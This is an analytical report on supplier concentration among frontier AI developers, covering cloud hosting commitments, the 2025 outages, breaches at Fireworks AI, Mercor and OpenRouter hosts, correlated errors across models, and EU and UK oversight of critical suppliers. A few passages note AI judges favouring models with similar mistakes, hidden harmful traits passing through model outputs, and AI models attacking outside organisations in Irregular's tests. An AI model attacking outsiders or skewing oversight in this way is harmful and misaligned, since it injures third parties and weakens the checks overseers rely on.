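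Anthropic's three main cloud providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also rents from SpaceXAI and, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from CoreWeave.

| Host | OpenAI | Anthropic | Host has its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion | At least $47.2 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | At least $110.0 billion | Yes |
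| Google | Amount not public | At least $121.3 billion | Yes |
| CoreWeave | Yes | $6.8 billion, as reported | No |
| Oracle | About $300 billion | None found | No |
| SpaceXAI | None found | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes |

OpenAI's figure for Amazon is AIStockWire's $248 billion minus Anthropic's share. The amounts are promises of future spending over different periods, so they do not show where any particular model runs today.

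As each company has spread its work over more hosts, the two have come to share at least four. When OpenAI used only Azure, an Azure failure could not stop Claude. Now it could affect both companies, though each has other hosts to fall back on. Wagner's banks likewise became more alike when each diversified.

Developers can share a hosting company but use separate buildings. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon had opened an $11 billion campus just for Anthropic, while Oracle was building one for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. A fire at either campus would directly affect only one developer, but a fault in the software that manages all of Amazon's data centres could affect both. SpaceXAI's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to sharing a site. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that describes Anthropic renting capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, which were built to train Grok.

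### What Anthropic has promised to pay

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026 and about half of the total before the end of 2030. Souissi (2026), in *L'IPO d'Anthropic*, puts the cancellable or conditional part at $186.2 billion. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected purchases whose amounts are not fixed.

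The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are hard to leave. Each sets a minimum payment, and Zinner notes that Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered. This right matters because, as Sean reports, Microsoft rents some of its own AI chips from other companies and told investors in October that they were arriving late.

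The SpaceXAI contracts are much easier to end. After initial periods that expire in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to spend about $3.1 billion a month under them once all the capacity is available. It could lose a major host through a business decision, without any technical fault, and would have little time to replace that much computing.

These terms make a backup expensive, because a developer pays for it on top of the minimum it already owes. By Sean's averages, Anthropic owes minimums of roughly $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft. If spending is a fair guide to capacity, Anthropic would lose almost half of its capacity from the three if it lost Google. Reserving that much elsewhere would add about $16.5 billion a year to its spending.

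Renting at the last minute costs even more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that computing bought on short-term contracts was significantly more expensive than comparable capacity on long-term ones. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in one quarter, even though there was no emergency. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its purchases around a low forecast of growth so that it can always pay its bills. A developer that plans this way and then grows quickly will have few idle machines.

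### Three outages in 2025

Three large outages in 2025 show how hosting failures affect AI services. The causes and times below come from the providers' published post-mortems. Most of what is known about the effects on AI services comes from news reports and status pages.

| Outage | Cause | Duration | AI services affected | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June | Blank fields in a policy update crashed the software that approves requests | More than 7 hours, though most regions recovered in about 2 | Google's Vertex AI, Cloudflare's Workers AI, some OpenAI logins | Machines that customers were already renting |
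| Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October | Two automated processes left a database without an internet address | About 14.5 hours | Perplexity | Claude |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | An oversized file crashed the software that carries customers' traffic | Nearly 6 hours, with most traffic restored after about 3 | ChatGPT, Claude | Gemini |

In the Google outage, the faulty update reached every region within seconds. Google's engineers had a fix ready within the hour, but in the biggest region so many copies of the crashed program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. That region took nearly three hours to recover.

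Amazon's outage began in one region, northern Virginia. A delayed automated process overwrote the address of a widely used database with an old version. A second process then deleted the old version as out of date, which left no address at all. Amazon restored the address in under three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual machines had lost track of the physical servers available, and didn't fully recover until the afternoon.

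Machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. A developer with spare machines switched on could have used them, but one that planned to rent replacements in the same region couldn't have started any. CNBC reported that week that Claude had stayed up because Anthropic spread its work over several clouds.

Four weeks later, a failure at Cloudflare took down ChatGPT and Claude together, and having several clouds did not help. Cloudflare is a network company that stands between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. A database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file went out to machines around the world, exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software that read it. The computers running the models were working, but people couldn't reach them.

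### Different clouds, same causes

Cloudflare was easy to overlook as a shared supplier because it doesn't run the models. OpenAI (2025) listed it as a data processor seven months before the outage, as the network that delivers OpenAI's API and the business versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) still listed Cloudflare in June 2026, at least for OpenAI's advertising tools.

Cloudflare also depends on other hosts. In the June outage, an outside cloud that ran part of its storage failed, and so did every request to Workers AI, its service for running models. A customer that used Google Cloud and kept Workers AI as a backup would have lost both at once. Cloudflare (2025) lists Google, Oracle and Amazon among the companies its products rely on, and CoreWeave and Nebius among those Workers AI relies on.

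Hosting suppliers also share chipmakers. Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI all rent out Nvidia chips, so a serious flaw in Nvidia's software could appear at all four. Anthropic reduces this risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's, but trouble there would mainly delay new data centres and would not shut down existing ones.

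Using several kinds of chip can keep an error from reaching every customer, but it also gives a developer more settings to get wrong. In a post-mortem from September 2025, Anthropic described three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One was a faulty setting on its Google chips, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds did not have that problem.

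Anthropic has also written software that decides which work runs on which chips and clouds. Forlini reports that the software took years of heavy investment and reduces the company's dependence on any one supplier. But if it failed, it could presumably interrupt work at every host, so it may itself be a common cause of failure.

Several data centres can lose power at once, even if they belong to different companies. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid within seconds. They switched to their own backup power, as intended. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, was more worried about the effect on the grid of suddenly having about 1,500 megawatts too much power.

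Backup power does not always work. In December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre interrupted ChatGPT for hours. OpenAI had copies of the affected databases in other regions, but it could not switch to them quickly because, according to its post-mortem, switching required manual work by the provider's staff.

### Moving work to another host

Copying a model is usually the easy part. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in less than three minutes. A petabyte of training data would take about 22 hours, but a developer can copy it in advance.

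If the new host uses a different kind of chip, engineers have to adapt the model's software. They also have to check that its answers are still as good, since the bugs at Anthropic did not stop the service and were hard to notice. A developer that has already done this work can redirect requests in minutes, but starting from scratch could take weeks or months.

Finally, the new host needs free capacity. Suppose a developer divides its work equally among n interchangeable hosts and wants to keep going if any one of them fails. The others must be able to take over its share, so the spare capacity, as a fraction of what the developer normally needs, is:

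Spare capacity = 1/(n − 1)

To have a full backup in case it loses any one host, a developer with two hosts must pay for twice the computers it needs. With three hosts, it must pay for 50% more than it needs, and with five, 25% more. Consolidation therefore makes a full backup more expensive, as long as hosts charge the same and the work can run on any of them. If work written for Google's chips can run only on those chips, hosts without them can't back it up.

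Customers also move when a service fails, and they may overload the services they move to. Claude and Perplexity went down on the day of a long ChatGPT outage in June 2024. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overwhelmed them, although nobody confirmed it. If that is what happened, one developer's hosting failure could interrupt the services of other developers that share no supplier with it.

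All this applies mainly to customer traffic, which is fairly easy to spread. Each question can be answered separately, so a developer can answer half of them in Texas and half in Virginia, on different chips. Large customers can also spread their own traffic by reaching a model through more than one company. Amazon offers Claude, for example, and The Next Web describes a joint product that builds OpenAI's models into Amazon's cloud. Those routes should keep working if the developer's own website is unreachable, unless they depend on the same failed machines.

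Training is different because thousands of chips have to work together. Each processes part of the data, and they must combine their results before beginning the next step. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and two sites must exchange 2 terabytes of results after it. On the 100-gigabit connection, the exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, but it owned all of them, used its own chips throughout and had a very fast private network between them.

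Training, by contrast, can tolerate short outages. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so an outage loses them only the work since the last save and the time until the machines return. A day's interruption may delay a model by a day without any customer noticing. A developer can therefore reasonably pay for a live backup for its customers and accept some interruptions in training. The main danger for training is losing a host for months, whether through a fire or a cancelled contract.

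### Smaller hosts and middlemen

Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 involved smaller companies that run AI models for others. Neither is known to have affected a frontier developer's own systems, but both show how access to several customers' secrets can go wrong.

Fireworks AI sells access to openly available models. On 6 October it found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the notices that Fireworks and its customers published. The intruder reached passwords and access keys that customers had stored with Fireworks and, for a limited number of accounts, datasets and incomplete copies of models. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

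Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks:

- Uber said that someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read data about drivers' licences. The access set off none of Uber's alerts.
- The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its AI agents' work. Those records contained further credentials, and an attacker used them to replace an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code with a tampered version. Cursor distributed it for about 11 hours.
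- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said that the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant.

Fireworks was a common cause of failure for its customers, and one of its own suppliers also failed. On 23 October a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines had a security incident, and the attacker used it to reach Fireworks a day later. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) connects the Notion conversations with this second incident. The companies have not confirmed that one intruder was behind everything.

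These customers could have limited the damage by giving Fireworks keys that opened only what it needed and by removing passwords from the records they gave it. A second host would have kept their services running while they cut Fireworks off, but it would not have protected them, and it would have held another set of keys.

The other case concerns OpenRouter, a middleman that passes customers' requests to whichever host is cheapest or fastest. It offers more than 600 models from over 80 hosts, and customers can ask it to use only hosts that promise not to keep their data. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested that promise. Dragos put unique access keys that it had never published into its requests, and people tried to use them, in some cases almost immediately. The leaks came from more than one host, and OpenRouter removed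 those hosts in November.

OpenRouter protects its customers well against outages, since another host can answer if one fails. But each extra host raises the risk of a leak. If a customer's requests eventually reach ten hosts, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%. Rašić advises customers to choose specific hosts they trust. A customer that chooses just one lowers the chance to 1% but loses the automatic backup.

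### Large clouds and small ones

The usual argument for large clouds is that they can afford better engineers, more data centres and round-the-clock security staff. The Fireworks and OpenRouter cases are consistent with this, but nobody has published comparable failure rates for large and small hosts. Large clouds have also had serious security failures. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

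Even Amazon's 14.5-hour outage amounts to only 0.17% of a year, and many small companies would probably have more downtime running their own data centres. But the outage affected thousands of businesses on the same morning, including some that a customer might have turned to instead.

How far a failure spreads depends more on how the host divides its systems than on its size. Google and Cloudflare both sent a faulty file to the whole world almost at once, so customers had no unaffected region to move to. Amazon's fault stayed mostly within one region, although customers elsewhere had trouble with services that depended on that region. Customers can get several fairly independent data centres from a large cloud that tries every change in one region first, but not from ten small hosts that all rent from that cloud.

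If large clouds are more reliable, developers have a reason to use large clouds, but not a reason to all use the same one. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several. Moving everything to a single cloud would add little reliability and remove the others as backups, though it could save some engineering work and perhaps earn a larger discount.

Another drawback of the largest clouds is that they compete with the developers they host. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first. A shortage would give all three that incentive at once, so Anthropic could lose capacity at several hosts even if none had an outage. CoreWeave and Oracle have no frontier models of their own to favour.

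Anthropic plans to reduce this dependence by leasing more equipment in data centres that partners find, power and manage for it. The plan, called Anthropic Direct, will also make it rely heavily on another supplier, Broadcom. Souissi puts Anthropic's commitments to Broadcom at $161.2 billion, more than the minimum it owes to any one of the three cloud providers.

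## Data suppliers

Losing a data supplier does not stop an AI developer's service, because the developer keeps the data it has bought and the models it has trained. The greater dangers are that a supplier could reveal what its customers are working on or sell the same faulty data to several of them.

### What developers buy and from whom

For years, suppliers mostly hired people to label images and text. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data market, describes how demand has moved to expert-written tasks and practice environments. A practice environment is simulated software, such as a copy of an online shop, in which an AI agent attempts a task many times. A program called a verifier checks each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

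This material is expensive. Huxiu's industry contacts quote 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) for one record of how somebody used an app, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. American recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Developers also license existing text. In 2024, for example, Reddit sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts.

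Mercor, which recruits experts and sells their work, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The table adds figures for Scale AI from Verdict, and for Surge AI and Handshake AI from the Chinese outlet Z Finance.

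| Supplier | Mainly sells | Developers it has served | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Expert work, practice environments | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | $614 million revenue, first half of 2026 |
| Scale AI | Human-labelled data | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | $870 million revenue, 2024 |
| Surge AI | Expert preferences between answers | Not named | About $1.2 billion revenue, 2024 |
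| Handshake AI | Expert work, model evaluation | Not named | About 800 full-time experts |

Some suppliers also serve developers in rival countries. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to sell to Chinese developers (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

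### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A data supplier learns a lot about its customers' plans. If a developer orders thousands of tasks in tax law, the supplier knows which skill the developer wants its next model to have and what the developer considers a good answer. Customers accept this as long as the supplier has no reason to help a competitor.

In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2025) reported concerns that Meta might gain insight into its rivals' work. Within days, Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cited five people who said that Google planned to stop working with Scale. Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. In 2024, it accounted for $150 million of Scale's revenue, or about 17%.

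Microsoft was considering a similar move, according to heise's *After Meta entry*. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale, but heise reports that OpenAI had decided to do so several months earlier. OpenAI's departure is therefore weaker evidence than Google's that customers left because of Meta.

Google could leave because it had other suppliers. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025) reports that it held talks with several of Scale's competitors in the same week. The newsletter ARPU relays that one of them, Labelbox, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue, and that Handshake's demand from top developers "tripled overnight". If earlier consolidation had left Scale as the only large supplier, its customers would have had to keep sharing their plans with a company almost half owned by a competitor, or do the work themselves.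 According to ARPU, many developers were looking to build their own teams of experts.

The episode shows that a developer can start to change data suppliers within days, much faster than it could leave a cloud contract with a minimum payment. The new suppliers first had to recruit people and teach them each customer's instructions, and the episode does not show how soon they could match Scale's quality or volume. A sudden tripling of demand suggests that backup suppliers may run short of capacity if several developers need them at once. Changing suppliers also could not remove the knowledge Scale had already gained.

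### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services and is downloaded millions of times a day. The code collected login credentials. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The company said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating.

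Mercor has not confirmed how much the hackers took. Reports that they had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed at the time of Nolan's article. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the attack as exposing training methods, which goes further than Mercor's statement.

Its customers reacted differently:

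- Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report that TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) summarises. It had not resumed the work by late July.
- OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its own training data. A spokesperson told WIRED that the incident did not affect OpenAI's user data, as Benzinga relays.
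- Anthropic also opened an investigation, according to The Next Web.

One break-in therefore gave at least three competing developers reason to worry about their secrets. If the hackers obtained training methods, they could compare how several developers approach the same problem, which a leak from a single developer would not allow. Using a second supplier might not have helped, because that supplier could also have run LiteLLM and would have held another copy of whatever the developer gave it.

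The breach seems to have done Mercor little commercial harm. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. But its annualized revenue was $2 billion in June, well above its half-year average of $1.2 billion. Its other customers may have seen the breach as a single event that Mercor could fix, unlike Meta's permanent stake in Scale. They may also have had no equally good source of experts.

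### Do models share errors because they share data?

A mistake in purchased data can affect every model whose developer trains on it. Even well-known collections contain many mistakes. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and that a check of 138 of them found substantial faults in 59.4%. These problems were meant for testing models, but training tasks often have the same form. If a verifier rejects correct programs, a model trained with it learns to write something else. Screening cannot catch every problem. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that training one model on another's outputs can pass on harmful traits that are invisible in the data.

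Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

| Public leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
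|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also matched more often, after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, model design. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

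Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two excellent models agree mostly because both are right. It extends this older formula:

Similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers.

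In one experiment, nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after a correction for accuracy. This matters for training data because developers increasingly use AI models to label and filter it. In a separate experiment with 12 pairs of models, a stronger model learned more from a weaker one's labels on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

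Neither study shows that shared data cause shared errors. Kim and colleagues compared models by company, design, size and accuracy, but not by training data. Goel and colleagues say that proving even the effects of similarity would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Another possible explanation is that some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kinds of leaderboard data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model had learned the same mistake from the same data, the question would look hard, and the correction would hide the shared mistake. OpenAI's models seemed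 almost unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity showed only when other companies' models were included. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell which explanation is right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoids this circularity by measuring difficulty with people. For each of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 100 people had given an answer, and Kohli counted a question as hard if they disagreed. The nine models came from seven families, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth:

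Effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine panel members were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy nine independent voters would have achieved. Finer measurement and other datasets raised that share to at most about a third. This weakens the case that difficulty explains most shared errors, although some questions may be hard for models but not for people.

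Other recent results point the same way but do not identify the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback as possible causes. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) had models label documents. In one dataset, when at least one of two models mislabeled a document, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated.

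The most direct test of shared data is in an older paper, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). It compared decision-making systems on standard fairness benchmarks and found that sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to receive bad outcomes from all of them. But those systems were much simpler than today's frontier models. A comparable test now, which none of these studies ran, would involve training some copies of one model on data from the same supplier and others on data from different suppliers, keeping everything else equal, and comparing their errors.

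Even if shared data are the main cause, using separate suppliers might not help much. Frontier developers all train on large amounts of public internet text, so their models would share many sources of error even if no two developers bought from the same company. The choice of supplier probably matters most for narrow skills that models learn mainly from purchased tasks.

### One supplier, separate teams or several suppliers

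The table compares four ways developers can buy data. The comparison is an inference from the Scale and Mercor cases and from how training data reach a model.

| Arrangement | A competitor buys into a supplier | Hackers break into a supplier | A supplier's data contain a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers use one supplier | All may want to leave at once | All may lose secrets | It may reach every model |
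| One supplier gives each developer a separate team | All may want to leave at once | Depends on whether the teams' computer systems are separate | It may stay with one developer |
| Each developer uses a different supplier | One has to leave | One may lose secrets | It mostly affects one developer |
| Every developer uses several suppliers | All can move work to the others | All may lose some secrets | It affects part of every developer's data |

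Separate teams would give some protection if they had their own staff, instructions and passwords. But that would remove much of the benefit of a large supplier, which can reuse its people and methods. Foody presents it as an advantage of Mercor that AI developers and other corporate customers share the same expert network and evaluation methods, and that lessons from one group improve the service to the other. Separate teams might also make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

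Common quality standards could reduce errors without reducing the number of suppliers. A standard might require a second expert to redo some tasks, or require suppliers to disclose which AI models helped produce the data. Requiring every supplier to use the same automated checker would be riskier, because they would all then miss the same kinds of error. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method for checking labels, warns that several AI judges may agree because they share a bias, not because the label is right.

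Developers already check data by training a model with and without a batch of it, comparing the results and blacklisting suppliers whose data do not help, according to Huxiu. This finds useless data, but it can miss a mistake that the developer's own tests also contain.

A developer with several suppliers can also check their work by giving two of them the same tasks. Suppose it buys 10,000 tasks at $1,500 each, for $15 million. Sending 500 of them to a second supplier adds $750,000, or 5%. If each supplier makes mistakes on 4% of tasks and the mistakes are independent, exactly one supplier will be wrong on about 38 of the 500, and the developer can examine those cases for a pattern. Both will be wrong on about one task, which the comparison could miss.

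The check works only if the suppliers are separate. Two suppliers that hired the same subcontractor, or used the same AI model to write their answers, could give many of the same wrong answers. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order in China that passed through several layers of subcontractors, leaving only 1.5–3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data were carefully labelled and the other 95% were padding.

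Comparing suppliers also means showing both of them the same plans. A developer worried about leaks could instead give legal tasks to one supplier and medical tasks to the other, so that a break-in at either would reveal less. But then the developer could not use one supplier's work to check the other's.

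## Oversight and contract terms for concentrated suppliers

Banks share suppliers too, and a failure at one cloud company can interrupt many of them at once. Financial regulators have responded mainly by supervising the suppliers that banks would find hardest to replace. They have not set a minimum number of suppliers or told banks to use fewer.

### How the EU supervises banks' suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, available on EUR-Lex) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. It starts from each firm's own contracts.

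A firm must keep a register of all its contracts for outside computing and data services, and mark those that support a critical or important function, such as payments. Before signing a contract that supports such a function, the firm must check whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on that supplier or a closely connected one. It must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service difficult to monitor.

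For critical functions, the contract must let the firm and its regulator inspect the supplier. The supplier must report anything that could seriously affect its service. If the firm leaves, the supplier must keep providing the service for a transition period. The firm also needs a tested exit plan that identifies alternatives.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisory authorities reviewed all the registers together to judge which suppliers were critical, then gave those suppliers a chance to respond. The criteria include how many financial firms depend on a supplier, how important those firms are and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Dependence through a subcontractor also counts, so a cloud company can qualify as critical even if many banks use it only through other software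 companies.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Accenture. Each supplier is overseen by one of the three authorities, which can demand documents, inspect buildings and recommend changes, for example to contract terms that could create a single point of failure.

The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information, resists an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not one that simply rejects the recommendation. The fine is at most 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months, which totals less than two days' turnover. A stronger threat is that national regulators may make banks end their contracts with a supplier that opposes an inspection.

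DORA also requires some firms to hire testers who attack their systems as real criminals would, and critical suppliers must cooperate. A firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after first learning of it. It must follow up with a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month of that.

According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and 29% of them began with a failure at an outside organisation. The total leaves out the roughly 15% of incidents that had no final report by the cut-off date. It also counts one cause many times because affected firms file their own reports, although the rules allow a supplier to file a single report for all its affected customers. The number of reports is therefore a better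 guide to how widely failures spread than to how often suppliers fail, as in the dispute over how many incidents Irregular had.

In February 2025, a storage fault stopped T2, the system that euro-area banks use for large payments, for about ten hours. The central banks that run T2 switched to a second site, but they had to check that the records were intact before they could resume. A shared supplier can therefore have public owners, close supervision and a backup, and still be unavailable for most of a working day.

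### The UK regime and international guidance

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under supervision on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* reports that the Treasury expects to add only a small number of others.

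UK regulators can make binding rules for these suppliers, whereas an EU overseer can only recommend changes. Under the UK rules, a supplier must test itself against a severe but plausible disruption every year and rehearse its incident response with a sample of its customers every two years. It must also share the results with its customers, as A-Team Insight, a financial technology publisher, explains. In a real incident, it must notify both the regulators and the firms that use it, according to Finextra.

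The UK rules also make a critical supplier responsible for managing the risks of depending on companies in its supply chain that are essential to its service. FCA (2024), the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, calls such a company a "key nth-party provider".

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, cannot impose such rules. Its 2023 toolkit, *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight*, gives regulators common definitions and suggests ways to identify suppliers whose failure could affect the whole system. In 2025 the FSB added a standard format for incident reports, so that a bank operating in several countries does not have to describe the same outage differently to each regulator.

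### How much of this reaches AI developers' suppliers

These regimes protect financial firms, so they cover an AI developer's supplier only if financial firms depend on it too.

| Supplier to AI developers | On the EU list | On the UK list |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Accenture | Yes | No |
| Cloudflare, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI | No | No |
| Irregular, METR | No | No |
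| Mercor, Scale AI | No | No |

Even at the companies on the lists, supervisors look mainly at the services that banks use. If DORA led Amazon to test its software updates more carefully, Anthropic would benefit wherever it used the same software. But an Amazon campus that serves only Anthropic would probably not be supervised, and neither would Accenture's model evaluations. Cloudflare is on neither list, although its failure in November 2025 took down both ChatGPT and Claude.

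The regimes may extend to AI developers themselves if they become critical suppliers to banks. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers would probably meet the EU's criteria for designation in future. AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable. A supplier can also apply for designation, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

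If the EU designated Anthropic, its overseer could ask for documents about the companies that host Claude, because a hosting failure could interrupt a bank's work. The overseer would have less reason to ask about evaluators or data suppliers, whose work is mostly finished before a bank uses the model. This is an inference from the wording of the rules, and a determined overseer might argue that a faulty safety test affects the quality of the service.

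For now, most of the pressure comes through customers' contracts. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (July 2026) urged financial firms to prepare for attacks that use advanced AI and to examine their whole supply chains. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the statement creates no new legal duties for AI companies. However, Goodwin expects banks to ask these companies more detailed questions about their cloud hosts and subcontractors, and to require them to pass DORA's terms on to their own suppliers.

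### Which clearing-house safeguards carry over

A clearing house's collateral, capital and default fund work because its losses are sums of money. A similar fund could compensate a developer for revenue lost during an outage, but it could not take back a stolen model or undo the release of a dangerous model that an evaluator had declared safe.

Two parts of the arrangement still seem useful for AI suppliers, though this is an inference rather than an established proposal. The first is the order of payment, because a supplier that must bear the first part of any loss has a reason to prevent it. The second is the common fund, which could pay outsiders. The organisations that AI models attacked in Irregular's tests had no contract with Irregular or its customers. A fund could compensate them promptly, and the companies could settle later who was at fault.

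Insurance could do some of this too, but developers that share a supplier also share its cover. Suppose an evaluator has $50 million of cover for any one event, and a leak costs each customer $100 million. If four developers use different evaluators and one evaluator leaks, its customer can recover half its loss. If all four use the same evaluator, they split the $50 million and each recover 12.5% of their loss. A contract that only requires "adequate insurance" could miss this, so the required cover should grow with the number of customers that one fault could affect. However, higher requirements would favour large evaluators and could increase concentration.

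### Notice, separation and spare capacity

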